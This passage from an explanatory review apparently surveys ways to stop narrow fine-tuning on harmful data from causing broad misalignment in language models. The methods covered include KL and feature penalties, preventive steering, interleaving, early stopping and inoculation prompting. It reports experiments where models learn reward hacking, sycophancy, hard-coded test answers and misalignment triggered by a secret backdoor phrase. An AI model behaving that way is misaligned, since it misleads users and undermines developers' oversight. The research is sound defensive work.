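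A trial run on a small model takes more compute but is probably a better guide. Ye and colleagues found their training sets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82% of the sets also changed the intended behaviour in a 14-billion-weight version. When the sets were tried on five other models, 72% worked in all five. This fell to 53% for the sets whose effects none of the AI auditors had predicted, so a trial run is least reliable for the changes a developer is unlikely to expect.

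Results from one model can also mislead when applied to another that was trained differently beforehand. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that documents from earlier training can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other.

After training, a developer who has already fitted a line for the relevant subjects can estimate the spread from the in-domain rate alone. Few developers will have such a line, because fitting one takes many training runs and a fixed judge. Direct tests for harmful traits are worth running whatever the forecast, and Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

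## Which changes to the training run keep the lesson narrow?

A developer can use a forecast to decide which traits to test, but it doesn't stop those traits from spreading. Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent the spread during training, while the developer still controls the data and the loss. They focused on companies that let customers fine-tune a model but can't check all the customers' data for harm. Such a company needs a correction that prevents broad misalignment, lets the model learn what the customer wants, and keeps its answers coherent.

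They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the harmful medical answers described earlier, and on similar sets of insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice. For each correction, they measured how often the model gave harmful answers to general questions and to new questions on the training subject. Ideally the first rate falls and the second stays high. The harmful answers on the training subject are the narrow lesson here, and a correction that stops the model from learning them might also interfere with useful lessons.

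### Penalising change

The KL penalty adds λ·D_KL to the ordinary training loss, L_CE, to keep the model close to the original. Kaczér and colleagues computed D_KL on the narrow training examples and set λ to 0.1. The penalty therefore rises as the model learns the bad legal advice, even if that learning would not spread to other subjects.

The feature-distance penalty, known as LDIFS, compares internal activations instead of output probabilities:

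L = L_CE + λ·‖x − x₀‖².

Here x is a list of the trained model's activations from every fifth layer at every token, and x₀ is the same list for the original model. This penalty had almost no effect on misalignment. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference, so the penalty may have been too weak at every strength tested.

### Supplying the trait during training

Preventive steering adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations while it trains, so that the weights have less need to learn it. Kaczér and colleagues first had the model answer a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. They kept the questions where both instructions worked and calculated

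e = average activations for the evil answers − average activations for the helpful answers.

During training, they replaced the activations h at one layer with

h + α·e,

where α sets the strength. They removed the vector once training was over.

To see why this might help, suppose a model has to be "evil" at strength 5 before it gives the training answers a high probability. If the vector supplies 4, the weights only have to supply 1, which is all that remains when the vector is removed. But the vector is removed for legal questions too, so the model may lose much of the narrow lesson.

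Kaczér and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which supplies the trait through an instruction in the training prompt instead of a vector.

### Mixing in other examples

Interleaving changes the training data but not the loss. Kaczér and colleagues spread ordinary, well-behaved examples evenly through the narrow ones. They took the ordinary examples from WildGuardMix, a public collection of mostly synthetic requests and answers on many subjects. In the main comparison they added 5%, or 270 examples for a narrow set of 5,400.

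They tried choosing the 270 at random, and also choosing them with a score. The score uses a few models that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned by training them on other subjects. For each candidate example,

s = (average loss under the misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε).

The loss is L_CE, defined earlier, which is low when a model assigns the answer high probability. If the misaligned models have an average loss of 1.8 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1.2, the score is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, ignoring ε. An answer with losses of 1.3 and 1.2 scores only 0.08. The small constant ε keeps answers with an unusually low aligned loss, which are often very short, from dominating the ranking.

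High-scoring answers are those that an aligned model is likely to give and a misaligned one is not. If the model became misaligned, these answers would become less probable and the loss would rise, so training on them counteracts the effect of the bad advice.

Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, because aligned models refuse harmful requests and misaligned ones often don't. Training on so many refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words. They admit this filter is crude and suggest using a language model instead.

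### How well did they work?

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-weight model trained on bad legal advice. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Correction | Harmful, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Preventive steering | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
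| Interleaving, random examples | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

The KL penalty and preventive steering nearly stopped the spread, but the model also learned much less of the narrow lesson. Interleaving stopped the spread and kept almost all of the lesson. Its main weakness is that many answers were still incoherent. There were fewer incoherent answers than with no correction, so the legal data probably caused most of the incoherence.

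Averaged over all four subjects, preventive steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6%, and selected interleaving reduced it by 94.3%. The difference is too small to matter because each figure comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues report the same KL setting on legal data twice, at 2.2% and 3.0%, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

Preventive steering can also do better on some data than the table shows. Kaczér and colleagues chose α = 5 because it reduced misalignment most consistently across subjects. On medical data, α = 1 reduced general misalignment from 19.8% to 2.5%, while 52.6% of the medical answers were still harmful, about the same as without steering. But on legal data the same strength left general misalignment at 9.5%, and on code it made 55% of general answers incoherent. The KL penalty did better on some data at a lower strength too. With λ = 0.03, it reduced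 the misalignment caused by insecure code from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no loss of the narrow lesson.

A company that has to choose one strength for all its customers can't try several and keep the best, as a developer with one dataset can. This favours interleaving, because the model learned the narrow lesson about equally well whether the share of selected examples was 5%, 50% or anywhere in between. General misalignment kept falling as that share rose.

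The 32-billion-weight version of the model needed more added data. With 5% of selected examples, 7.9% of its general answers were harmful after medical training, compared with 35.4% without a correction. With 50%, the rate fell to 0.4%, and the model still gave harmful answers to 60.3% of medical questions. Preventive steering almost removed the lesson, reducing harmful medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2%.

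The refusal filter also mattered more in the larger model. Without it, 5% of high-scoring examples left general misalignment at 13.8% to 16.7% on the three advice datasets, which was higher than with random examples. With the filter, the selected examples did clearly better than random ones on medical data but slightly worse on legal and security data. The score is therefore less dependable than the smaller model's results suggest.

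Kaczér and colleagues also tested a simpler variant, which did surprisingly well. They took random prompts from WildGuardMix and had the original model write the answers, which makes the added data on-policy. In the larger model, 50% of this data reduced general misalignment to between 0% and 1.4% on the four datasets, and almost none of the general answers were incoherent. Selected examples written by other models reduced it to between 0.2% and 0.4%, but left 8% to 10% of the answers incoherent. The on-policy version also needs no misaligned models for scoring, so it may be the better choice when the developer can run that much extra training.

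The subject and setting of the added examples also matter. *Conditional misalignment* found that ordinary interleaving can leave misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the training data. To prevent this, *ContextLift* (2026) places the well-behaved examples in contexts taken from the fine-tuning data, so that a context resembling that data no longer triggers the bad advice. On held-out security, legal and medical prompts, 93% to 99% of the answers were still harmful, almost the same as with ordinary interleaving, so the model kept nearly all of the narrow lesson.

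Sometimes the developer doesn't want the narrow lesson at all, because the harmful examples are mistakes in an otherwise good dataset. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested two ways to handle such examples, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the harmful examples with corrected answers to the same questions reduced broad misalignment more than deleting them did, because the corrected answers counteract the bad advice that remains in the data. Someone still has to find the harmful examples, and Epifano's automatic method for locating them failed on new data.

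### Do the corrections get in the way of useful training?

Kaczér and colleagues tested the corrections on arithmetic problems with redefined operators. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of the usual 10. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three versions with redefined operators. With the KL penalty, it solved 0% to 1%, no more than before training. The other corrections did little or no harm to accuracy.

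This test is extreme because the original model treats the right answers as wrong. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the KL penalty did no harm. The original model scored zero, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Preventive steering did better still, averaging 48.9% over five runs compared with 40.7% without it. Kaczér and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest the vector may prevent overfitting.

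Preventive steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve school maths problems, and a judge model rewarded correct answers in the right format. The table shows accuracy on 100 new problems, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With preventive steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
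| With KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, λ = 1 | 61.3% |
| With 5% interleaving | 91.3% |

The likely reason is that the model has to write its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the vector changes the answers it learns from, whereas the example answers in supervised fine-tuning are fixed. If the vector makes the model's answers bad, few earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. Kaczér and colleagues saw the reward collapse in these runs. The company in the medical example trains its assistant with a reward model, so it would do better to alternate its reinforcement learning with batches of ordinary supervised examples, which is how interleaving worked here.

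Preventive steering can also have side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, and added the matching vector during training. On the usual checks, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed and answers stayed coherent, but the models' compliance with harmful requests changed substantially.

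Steering against hallucination made the models safer. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 61.0% to 22.0% in a Llama model. Much of this improvement may only have reversed damage from the hallucination data, which seems to have weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, fell slightly on a second and didn't change on a third.

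The steering also left much of the target trait in place. Training had raised the share of answers showing the traits to between 89% and 100%, and the strongest steering left it between 28% and 95%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, but many of these changes are large. A developer who uses preventive steering should therefore test refusals as well as the trait.

### Where the penalty applies

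The KL penalty blocked so much of the narrow lesson partly because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the narrow data. The toy model with two features shows the effect of applying the penalty to other prompts instead. In this model, a squared penalty on the trait can stand in for D_KL, since the original model doesn't have the trait.

| Penalty | Trait on medical prompts | Trait on other prompts |
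|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.476 |
| On ten medical prompts | 0.488 | 0.244 |
| On ten other prompts | 0.916 | 0.076 |

A penalty on medical prompts adds 10(b + d)² to the loss and weakens the trait everywhere in the same proportion. A penalty on other prompts adds 10b², which weakens only the general feature. Interleaving ten contrasting examples adds the same 10b² term, so the two corrections are equivalent in the toy model.

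In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods and found that their effects differ in real models. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and allowed each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical lesson. A KL penalty computed on the same 300 examples gave one of the two best trade-offs between alignment and learning the lesson. The other came from direct preference optimisation, which needed pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

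One reason may be that the KL penalty uses more of the information in each example. Ordinary training only raises the probability of one written answer, while the penalty keeps the model's probabilities for every possible next token close to the original model's.

This result seems to conflict with that of Kaczér and colleagues, who cut the misalignment caused by medical data from 19.8% to 4.4% by mixing in 270 random examples. The number of examples was nearly the same, so their variety probably explains the different results. WildGuardMix covers a wide range of requests, while the set Azarbal and colleagues used had only 221 distinct examples. Mixing worked better when they replaced it with a more diverse safety dataset. They also counted any answer with an alignment score below 80 as misaligned, a much stricter standard than the usual 30.

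Their second experiment is closer to the spillover that an ordinary developer might cause by accident. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at maths, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to other maths problems and to questions about capital cities and medicine, even when it could answer them correctly itself.

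As a correction, Azarbal and colleagues used examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. The most promising method was gradient projection. If g is the weight change that the maths data calls for and a is the one that the correction data calls for, the method replaces g with

g − (g·a / a·a)·a,

so that learning maths neither helps nor undoes what the correction data teaches. A KL penalty on the correction data also looked promising, as did a penalty on changes in the model's activations on that data. The second of these is very similar to the feature-distance penalty that failed on narrow data, which is further evidence that the choice of prompts matters. But results varied widely over six runs, and only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about them. Corrective data may have to come from close to the tasks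 that the developer wants to protect.

Zhao and colleagues used the same idea to confine a habit to one system prompt. They taught the habit under that prompt and applied a KL penalty only under the model's default prompt:

L = L_task(training prompt) + λ·D_KL(default prompt).

In both models, the habit then stayed about as common under the training prompt but appeared less often under other prompts, including ones absent from training. This helps only if a developer can put a fixed system prompt in front of every medical conversation and use a different prompt for other topics, such as cooking.

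A penalty can also target particular features inside the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and looked for features that had changed, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They chose 20 that caused misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the misaligned one. Then they trained the original model again with an extra penalty,

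L_block = average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is a feature's strength in the model being trained and z₀ its strength in the original. The penalty is zero unless a feature grows beyond its original strength. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the signs are reversed.

Penalising the same 20 features worked in six subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. On average, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and learning of the narrow lesson by only about 4%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. It gave a better trade-off than the KL penalty, preventive steering and inoculation prompting, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with interleaving. An earlier experiment blocked shared misalignment directions completely, which also prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson. A limited penalty on a few features seems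 to interfere less with that learning.

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several passes through the data, even under a strong penalty and even when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalised one. A new search of the same layer then found other features that could cause misalignment. The model had probably learned another way to produce the same behaviour, so a developer can't choose the features once and rely on that choice however long training lasts. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which few developers have.

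### What the corrections cost

All of these corrections are cheap compared with expert feedback. The table uses an example from Kaczér and colleagues, in which training a 7-billion-weight model on 6,000 examples takes about 0.8 GPU-hours. They assume that training on an example takes nine times as much compute as running the model on it once.

| Correction | Extra computing per run | Preparation |
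|---|---|---|
| KL or feature-distance penalty | About 11%, for running the original model on each example | None |
| Preventive steering | Almost none | Less than 1 GPU-hour for the vector |
| Interleaving, 5% random examples | 5% | None |
| Interleaving, 5% selected examples | 5% | About 3 GPU-hours |

Selected interleaving requires scoring 10,000 candidates with one aligned and three misaligned models, which takes 0.7 GPU-hours. Training the three misaligned models takes about another 2.4 GPU-hours, which Kaczér and colleagues leave out of their estimate. This preparation would add little to the total GPU time of a company that fine-tunes a hundred models, but a developer who trains only one would use about four times as much GPU time on preparation as on training. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the preparation still costs only about $6, compared with the $135 worked out earlier for one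 expert-written training example.

Finding the right strength takes more work, because each setting needs its own training run and tests. On-policy interleaving also requires the model to write the added answers, and the table doesn't include that step.

The many experiments on these corrections cover a narrow range of conditions. Most of the results in the main comparison come from single runs on two models from one family, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, the rates changed but the ranking of the methods did not. They tested only three harmless tasks, and all their misaligned models learned from deliberately harmful data. Nobody in these studies tried to stop a useful trait, such as medical caution, from spreading to unrelated questions, such as ones about bread. The medical company could adapt selected interleaving by first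 training a few overcautious models and then choosing ordinary answers to which those models assign low probability, but nobody has tested this.

### Stopping early

A developer can also leave the data and the loss unchanged and train for less time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved a copy of each about every five steps, in a run of about 40 steps. They did the same with secure code as a control. They tested each copy on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge model scored the completions for alignment.

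To measure how much of the narrow task a copy had learned, they used

progress = (C_start − C_now) / (C_start − C_end),

where C is a score for the security of the model's code. If the score starts at 90, ends at 10 and currently stands at 18, the model has made 90% of its progress. A copy counted as safe if its alignment was not significantly worse than that of the matching secure-code copy. The table shows the last safe copy in the seven runs that became misaligned.

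| Model | Run | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, the developer could have stopped training before that point and kept at least 90% of the task. But the right time to stop is hard to know in advance. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 in one run and only until step 12 in the other, so a developer can't rely on the stopping point from an earlier run.

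"Safe" is also a weak standard here, because it only means the test found no significant difference. A smaller test would detect fewer differences, so later copies would count as safe. A careful developer would choose a stopping point with one set of questions and check it with another.

Early stopping worked much less well on medical data. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and on average, the last safe copy had made only 38.6% of the progress. None of the models could keep 90% of the progress and stay aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because medical advice is closer in meaning to the test sentences, several of which concern harm and human safety.

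Part of the contrast may arise because they measured progress by the model's behaviour for code but by the training loss for medicine. The training loss can keep falling long after the behaviour has stopped changing. This could also explain why Zhang and colleagues found a less hopeful pattern, with general alignment getting steadily worse as the training loss fell in most of their runs.

Some commercial services return only the finished model, so customers can't choose a copy from earlier in training. Schreiber and Goldstein instead tried a lower learning rate when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment between it and the version trained on secure code shrank by 76.5%.

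Early stopping needs no extra training on the main data, but it requires a lot of measurement. The developer has to save copies during training and test each one on both the narrow task and the traits that might spread. To follow Schreiber and Goldstein exactly, the developer also has to train a control model on good answers to similar prompts, which doubles the amount of training. With eight copies of each model and 720 completions per copy, a judge has to score 11,520 completions. The developer also has to test more than one trait, because in the 15 runs where alignment or truthfulness got worse, both got worse in only five.

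The medical company could score each saved copy for proper caution on medical questions and for needless warnings on recipes, then keep the last copy before the warnings became common. This only works if the model learns proper caution before it starts adding needless warnings. In the flattery experiments described earlier, the trait was almost as common in other subjects as in the training subject, however thoroughly the model had learned it. If caution spreads the same way, no copy will have the caution without the warnings, and the company will have to change the data or the loss instead.

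## Can a training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait keep it from being learned?

Another option is inoculation prompting, which changes only the training prompts and leaves the example answers and the loss as they are. The developer adds an instruction to the prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction adds only a few tokens to each example. In many experiments, the trained model shows much less of the trait than one trained without the instruction, even though asking for the trait sounds likely to make the problem worse.

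### Capitals without the Spanish

Tan and colleagues first tried this on the maths answers in Spanish capitals described earlier. To teach the capitals but not the Spanish, they put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question, kept the answers as they were, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1. When they removed the prompt and gave the model ordinary chat requests, it answered in English, often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers. When they instead trained with an instruction to use capitals, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

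They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested each model under two system prompts, one of which also asked for concise answers. The table shows how often each model displayed one trait without the other.

| Training prompt asked for | English capitals | Spanish without capitals | English capitals, concise | Spanish without capitals, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
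| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model in the first row scores close to zero throughout because it usually showed both traits. Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculating against Spanish produced the wanted combination in 35% or 75% of answers, depending on a small change to the test prompt. It also weakened the capitals in GPT-4.1, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

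### One prompt for three datasets

Tan and colleagues then used the method against emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on the harmless cheating from *School of Reward Hacks*, and on a new dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. In the new dataset, a user asks the assistant about its taste in music, colours or architecture, and it names something few people like, such as out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. These answers are harmless, but training on them still caused some misalignment, while training on popular preferences caused none.

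The same training prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and without the prompt they kept writing insecure code, gaming simple tests and preferring unpopular things. The method also worked in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, where there was less misalignment to prevent. Tan and colleagues counted answers with an alignment score below 50 as misaligned, instead of the usual 30, so their rates aren't comparable with most of those given earlier.

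The prompt's effect depended heavily on its content. For insecure code, one successful prompt described a model whose code often has a subtle error but which is otherwise helpful and harmless. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not prevent misalignment. Prompts with the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

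### Useful skills from flawed examples

Tan and colleagues' misalignment datasets taught little that a developer would want. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, looked at a more common problem, in which the examples teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. They tested it in four settings:

| Training examples | Unwanted trait | Result with inoculation |
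|---|---|---|
| Python functions that pass the visible test by returning a fixed value | Hard-coding answers | With two of four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience goes with a high rating | Relying on the mention of ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost |
| Greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer is always right | Confirming wrong answers | Most prompts stating that the user is right reduced the habit, with a small loss in maths |
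| Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced it, and persuasiveness rose slightly |

The first result is surprising because every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think these answers still taught the model Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Inoculation also did better than the simpler approach of training on ordinary prompts and adding a safety instruction only at test time. Prompts that asked for something irrelevant, such as avoiding the programming language C#, did much worse than those that asked for hard-coding.

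Small changes in wording could greatly weaken the effect here as well. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced the praise but left the model just as likely to confirm wrong answers. A developer therefore has to name the exact behaviour to prevent, because naming a related one may not work.

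Testing prompts on the original model can help in choosing one. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted trait before training with how well it later inoculated against that trait. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and hard-coding in Mixtral, an instruction-trained model. A correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation, so this test is better for discarding weak prompts than for finding the best one. In the sycophancy setting, every prompt that failed to bring out the trait also failed to inoculate against it.

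### Why would asking for a trait prevent it?

Both groups say the prompt works because it reduces how strongly training pushes the weights towards the unwanted trait. Training changes the weights most when the model gives the example answers a low probability. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training teaches it little about speaking Spanish. Answers in capital letters are still improbable, so the model learns to write in capitals. Preventive steering relies on the same idea.

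Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough formula. If training fully teaches the model to match the examples, then

change in ordinary use = k × (trait level in the training answers − trait level that the prompt produces before training),

where k measures how well a change learned with the prompt carries over to use without it. For illustration, suppose k is 0.8 and the training answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait at a level of 90 out of 100. Before training, the model shows the unwanted trait at 10 and the wanted one at 30.

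| Training prompt | Unwanted trait under the prompt, before training | Unwanted trait in use, after training | Wanted trait under the prompt, before training | Wanted trait in use, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Weak | 50 | 42 | 30 | 78 |
| Strong | 85 | 14 | 30 | 78 |
| Strong, but also brings out the wanted trait | 85 | 14 | 70 | 46 |

Without an added prompt, training and use have the same context, so k is 1. The last row shows that inoculation can fail if the prompt also brings out the wanted trait, because the model then learns less of that trait too.

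Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits, using a training prompt that asked for the unwanted one. When the answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from learning almost any of it, while most of the playfulness remained. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. Across 32 combinations of data, prompt and trait, k was consistently close to 1.

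The medical company could easily run into this problem. A training prompt that asked for extreme caution would bring out both the wanted caution about ibuprofen and the needless warnings about bread, so the model might learn neither. A prompt describing an assistant that adds pointless warnings on every subject would be a better candidate. It resembles the "malicious" prompt, which reduced the broad trait while the model kept the narrow one. But nobody has tried this kind of prompt on a trait like caution.

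Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a model what to expect from a prompt that otherwise had nothing to do with the trait. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, using different prompts:

- With "You are a helpful assistant", the German spread, and the model began to speak German as Bob.
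- With "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob, just as it did with an explicit instruction to speak German.
- With "You are Alice" but without the first stage of training, it spoke German as Bob.

The same words therefore worked only after the model had learned to expect German from them. In a similar experiment, where Alice wrote in capitals and Bob spoke Spanish, the Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was clearly weaker than a direct request for capitals.

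The explanation also accounts for the earlier control in which users asked for insecure code to teach a class. Tan and colleagues point out that this request works as an inoculation prompt because it makes insecure code the expected answer. In their tests, models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers and confirmed that inoculation prompts made these answers more probable before the model had learned from them. The prompts also nearly removed the part of the training signal that pushes the model's activations towards an "evil" direction, while neutral prompts did not. But inoculation still worked when the researchers removed that part of the signal in another way, so removing it can't be the whole mechanism.

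If inoculation only reduces the pressure to learn a trait, it should do little about a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues found this when they continued training a heavily "evil" model on the same kind of data. Compared with training without a correction, inoculation lowered the model's score by only 0.7 points out of 100, while preventive steering lowered it by 61. A single fixed prompt lowered the score slightly more than the three varied prompts they normally used, but the reduction was still modest.

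Two results fit the explanation less well. Some prompts kept Qwen-2-7B, a base model, from learning to hard-code answers even though they hadn't made it hard-code anything before training. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor instruction following, which explains why the prompts had no effect at first but not why they worked in training. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on number lists written by a copy that had been told to love owls, and the trained model then named owls as its favourite animal more often. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the prompt.

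### How much comes from changing the prompt?

Inoculation also makes the training prompts different from the prompts the model receives after training, and that difference alone can weaken what the model learned. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven inoculation experiments and found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. This affects wanted traits too, so researchers who measure only the unwanted trait could mistake a general loss of learning for selective learning.

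The failed placebo suggests that this is not the main reason inoculation works. Grant and colleagues also tested irrelevant prompts. After training with neutral or random sentences, the model kept 95% to 97% of the "evil" score it would have had without a correction. Prompts asking for sycophancy left 66% on average, but results varied widely between prompts. The test prompt still had some influence, since testing with a different system prompt from the one used in training removed most of the "evil" behaviour that remained after inoculation.

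A more serious concern is that inoculation can also stop the model from learning wanted traits. Grant and colleagues measured this by writing the "evil" training answers in capitals, a harmless trait for the model to keep. Without a correction, the trained model scored 91.9 for "evil" and wrote 99.4% in capitals. With three inoculation prompts used at random, it scored 31.5 and wrote 54.8% in capitals. The researchers had chosen the number of prompts so that at least half of the capitals would remain. A single fixed prompt prevented the "evil" behaviour almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals. The researchers trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which made inoculation suppress the capitals more than it would in the usual set-up.

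Riché and Warncke recommend rephrasing the inoculation prompt across the training examples, which reduced the dependence on one exact prompt. But varying the prompt weakened the protection in Grant and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, where the score after training was 5.6 with a single prompt and 41.1 with three, compared with 94.1 without inoculation. The developer may therefore have to give up some protection to keep more of the wanted trait.

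### Known limits

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to know the unwanted trait in advance to write the prompt. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to show the trait when someone asked for it. One of these, a base version of Qwen 2.5, also complied with more harmful requests in general. Tan and colleagues saw a slight increase in harmful answers too, but it was not statistically significant. They suggest inoculating before safety training.

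Longer training can also weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw this in preliminary tests on hard-coding and Reddit replies, and suspect that training gradually changes how the model responds to the inoculation prompt. Adding general instruction-following examples might help prevent this change.

Inoculating against a trait that isn't in the data is less risky. Wichers and colleagues tried this in four settings and found no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks in any of them. On the Reddit data, however, the model became worse at following instructions.

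The method has also failed on some harder problems. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested it on a dataset of realistic reward hacks, which had caused deeper misalignment than the standard datasets. None of the prompts cleanly reduced the misalignment. Sycophancy is difficult because the model has to correct the user's mistake as well as stop agreeing. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the greatest-common-divisor test so that models couldn't pass it with a shortcut, and found that inoculated models rarely gave genuine corrections.

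Both original papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an inoculation prompt may lead it to try more of the bad behaviour, much as happened with preventive steering. The medical company trains with a reward model, so it would have to allow for this. But developers have since used inoculation in production reinforcement learning.

### Inoculating only some examples

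When only part of a dataset shows the unwanted trait, a developer can add the prompt to that part alone. Tan and colleagues tried this with a mixture of French and Spanish answers. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

Adding the inoculation prompt only to the bad examples requires someone to find them, and it doesn't always help. In small single-run tests on Qwen2.5-7B, half of the training answers were evil, sycophantic or made up. Inoculating only those answers preserved more of a wanted habit of writing in capitals than inoculating every example did, but it made almost no difference to a wanted habit of citing sources. Wichers and colleagues inoculated every example in an even mixture of hard-coded and correct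 solutions, and still got a model that solved more problems than the original.

A training prompt can help even when the developer doesn't know exactly what is wrong with the data. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure coding examples that contained a secret trigger phrase with 6,000 secure ones that didn't. They trained with a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when "an unusual token" appears. The prompt didn't name the phrase or mark the bad examples, but it largely stopped the trigger from causing misalignment. It still had to mention that some trigger existed; "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was ineffective here.

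Developers can also generate the prompt automatically. A language model can read the data and describe anything suspicious, or a sparse autoencoder can show which features are stronger in the training answers than in the model's own. In the small tests on Qwen2.5-7B, prompts written from such features made the trained model show less of the bad trait in the data, but did little against other bad traits that the training also strengthened. This kind of spillover is the hardest to foresee, so the forecasts described earlier might be a better source of prompts.

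### Stratified prompts

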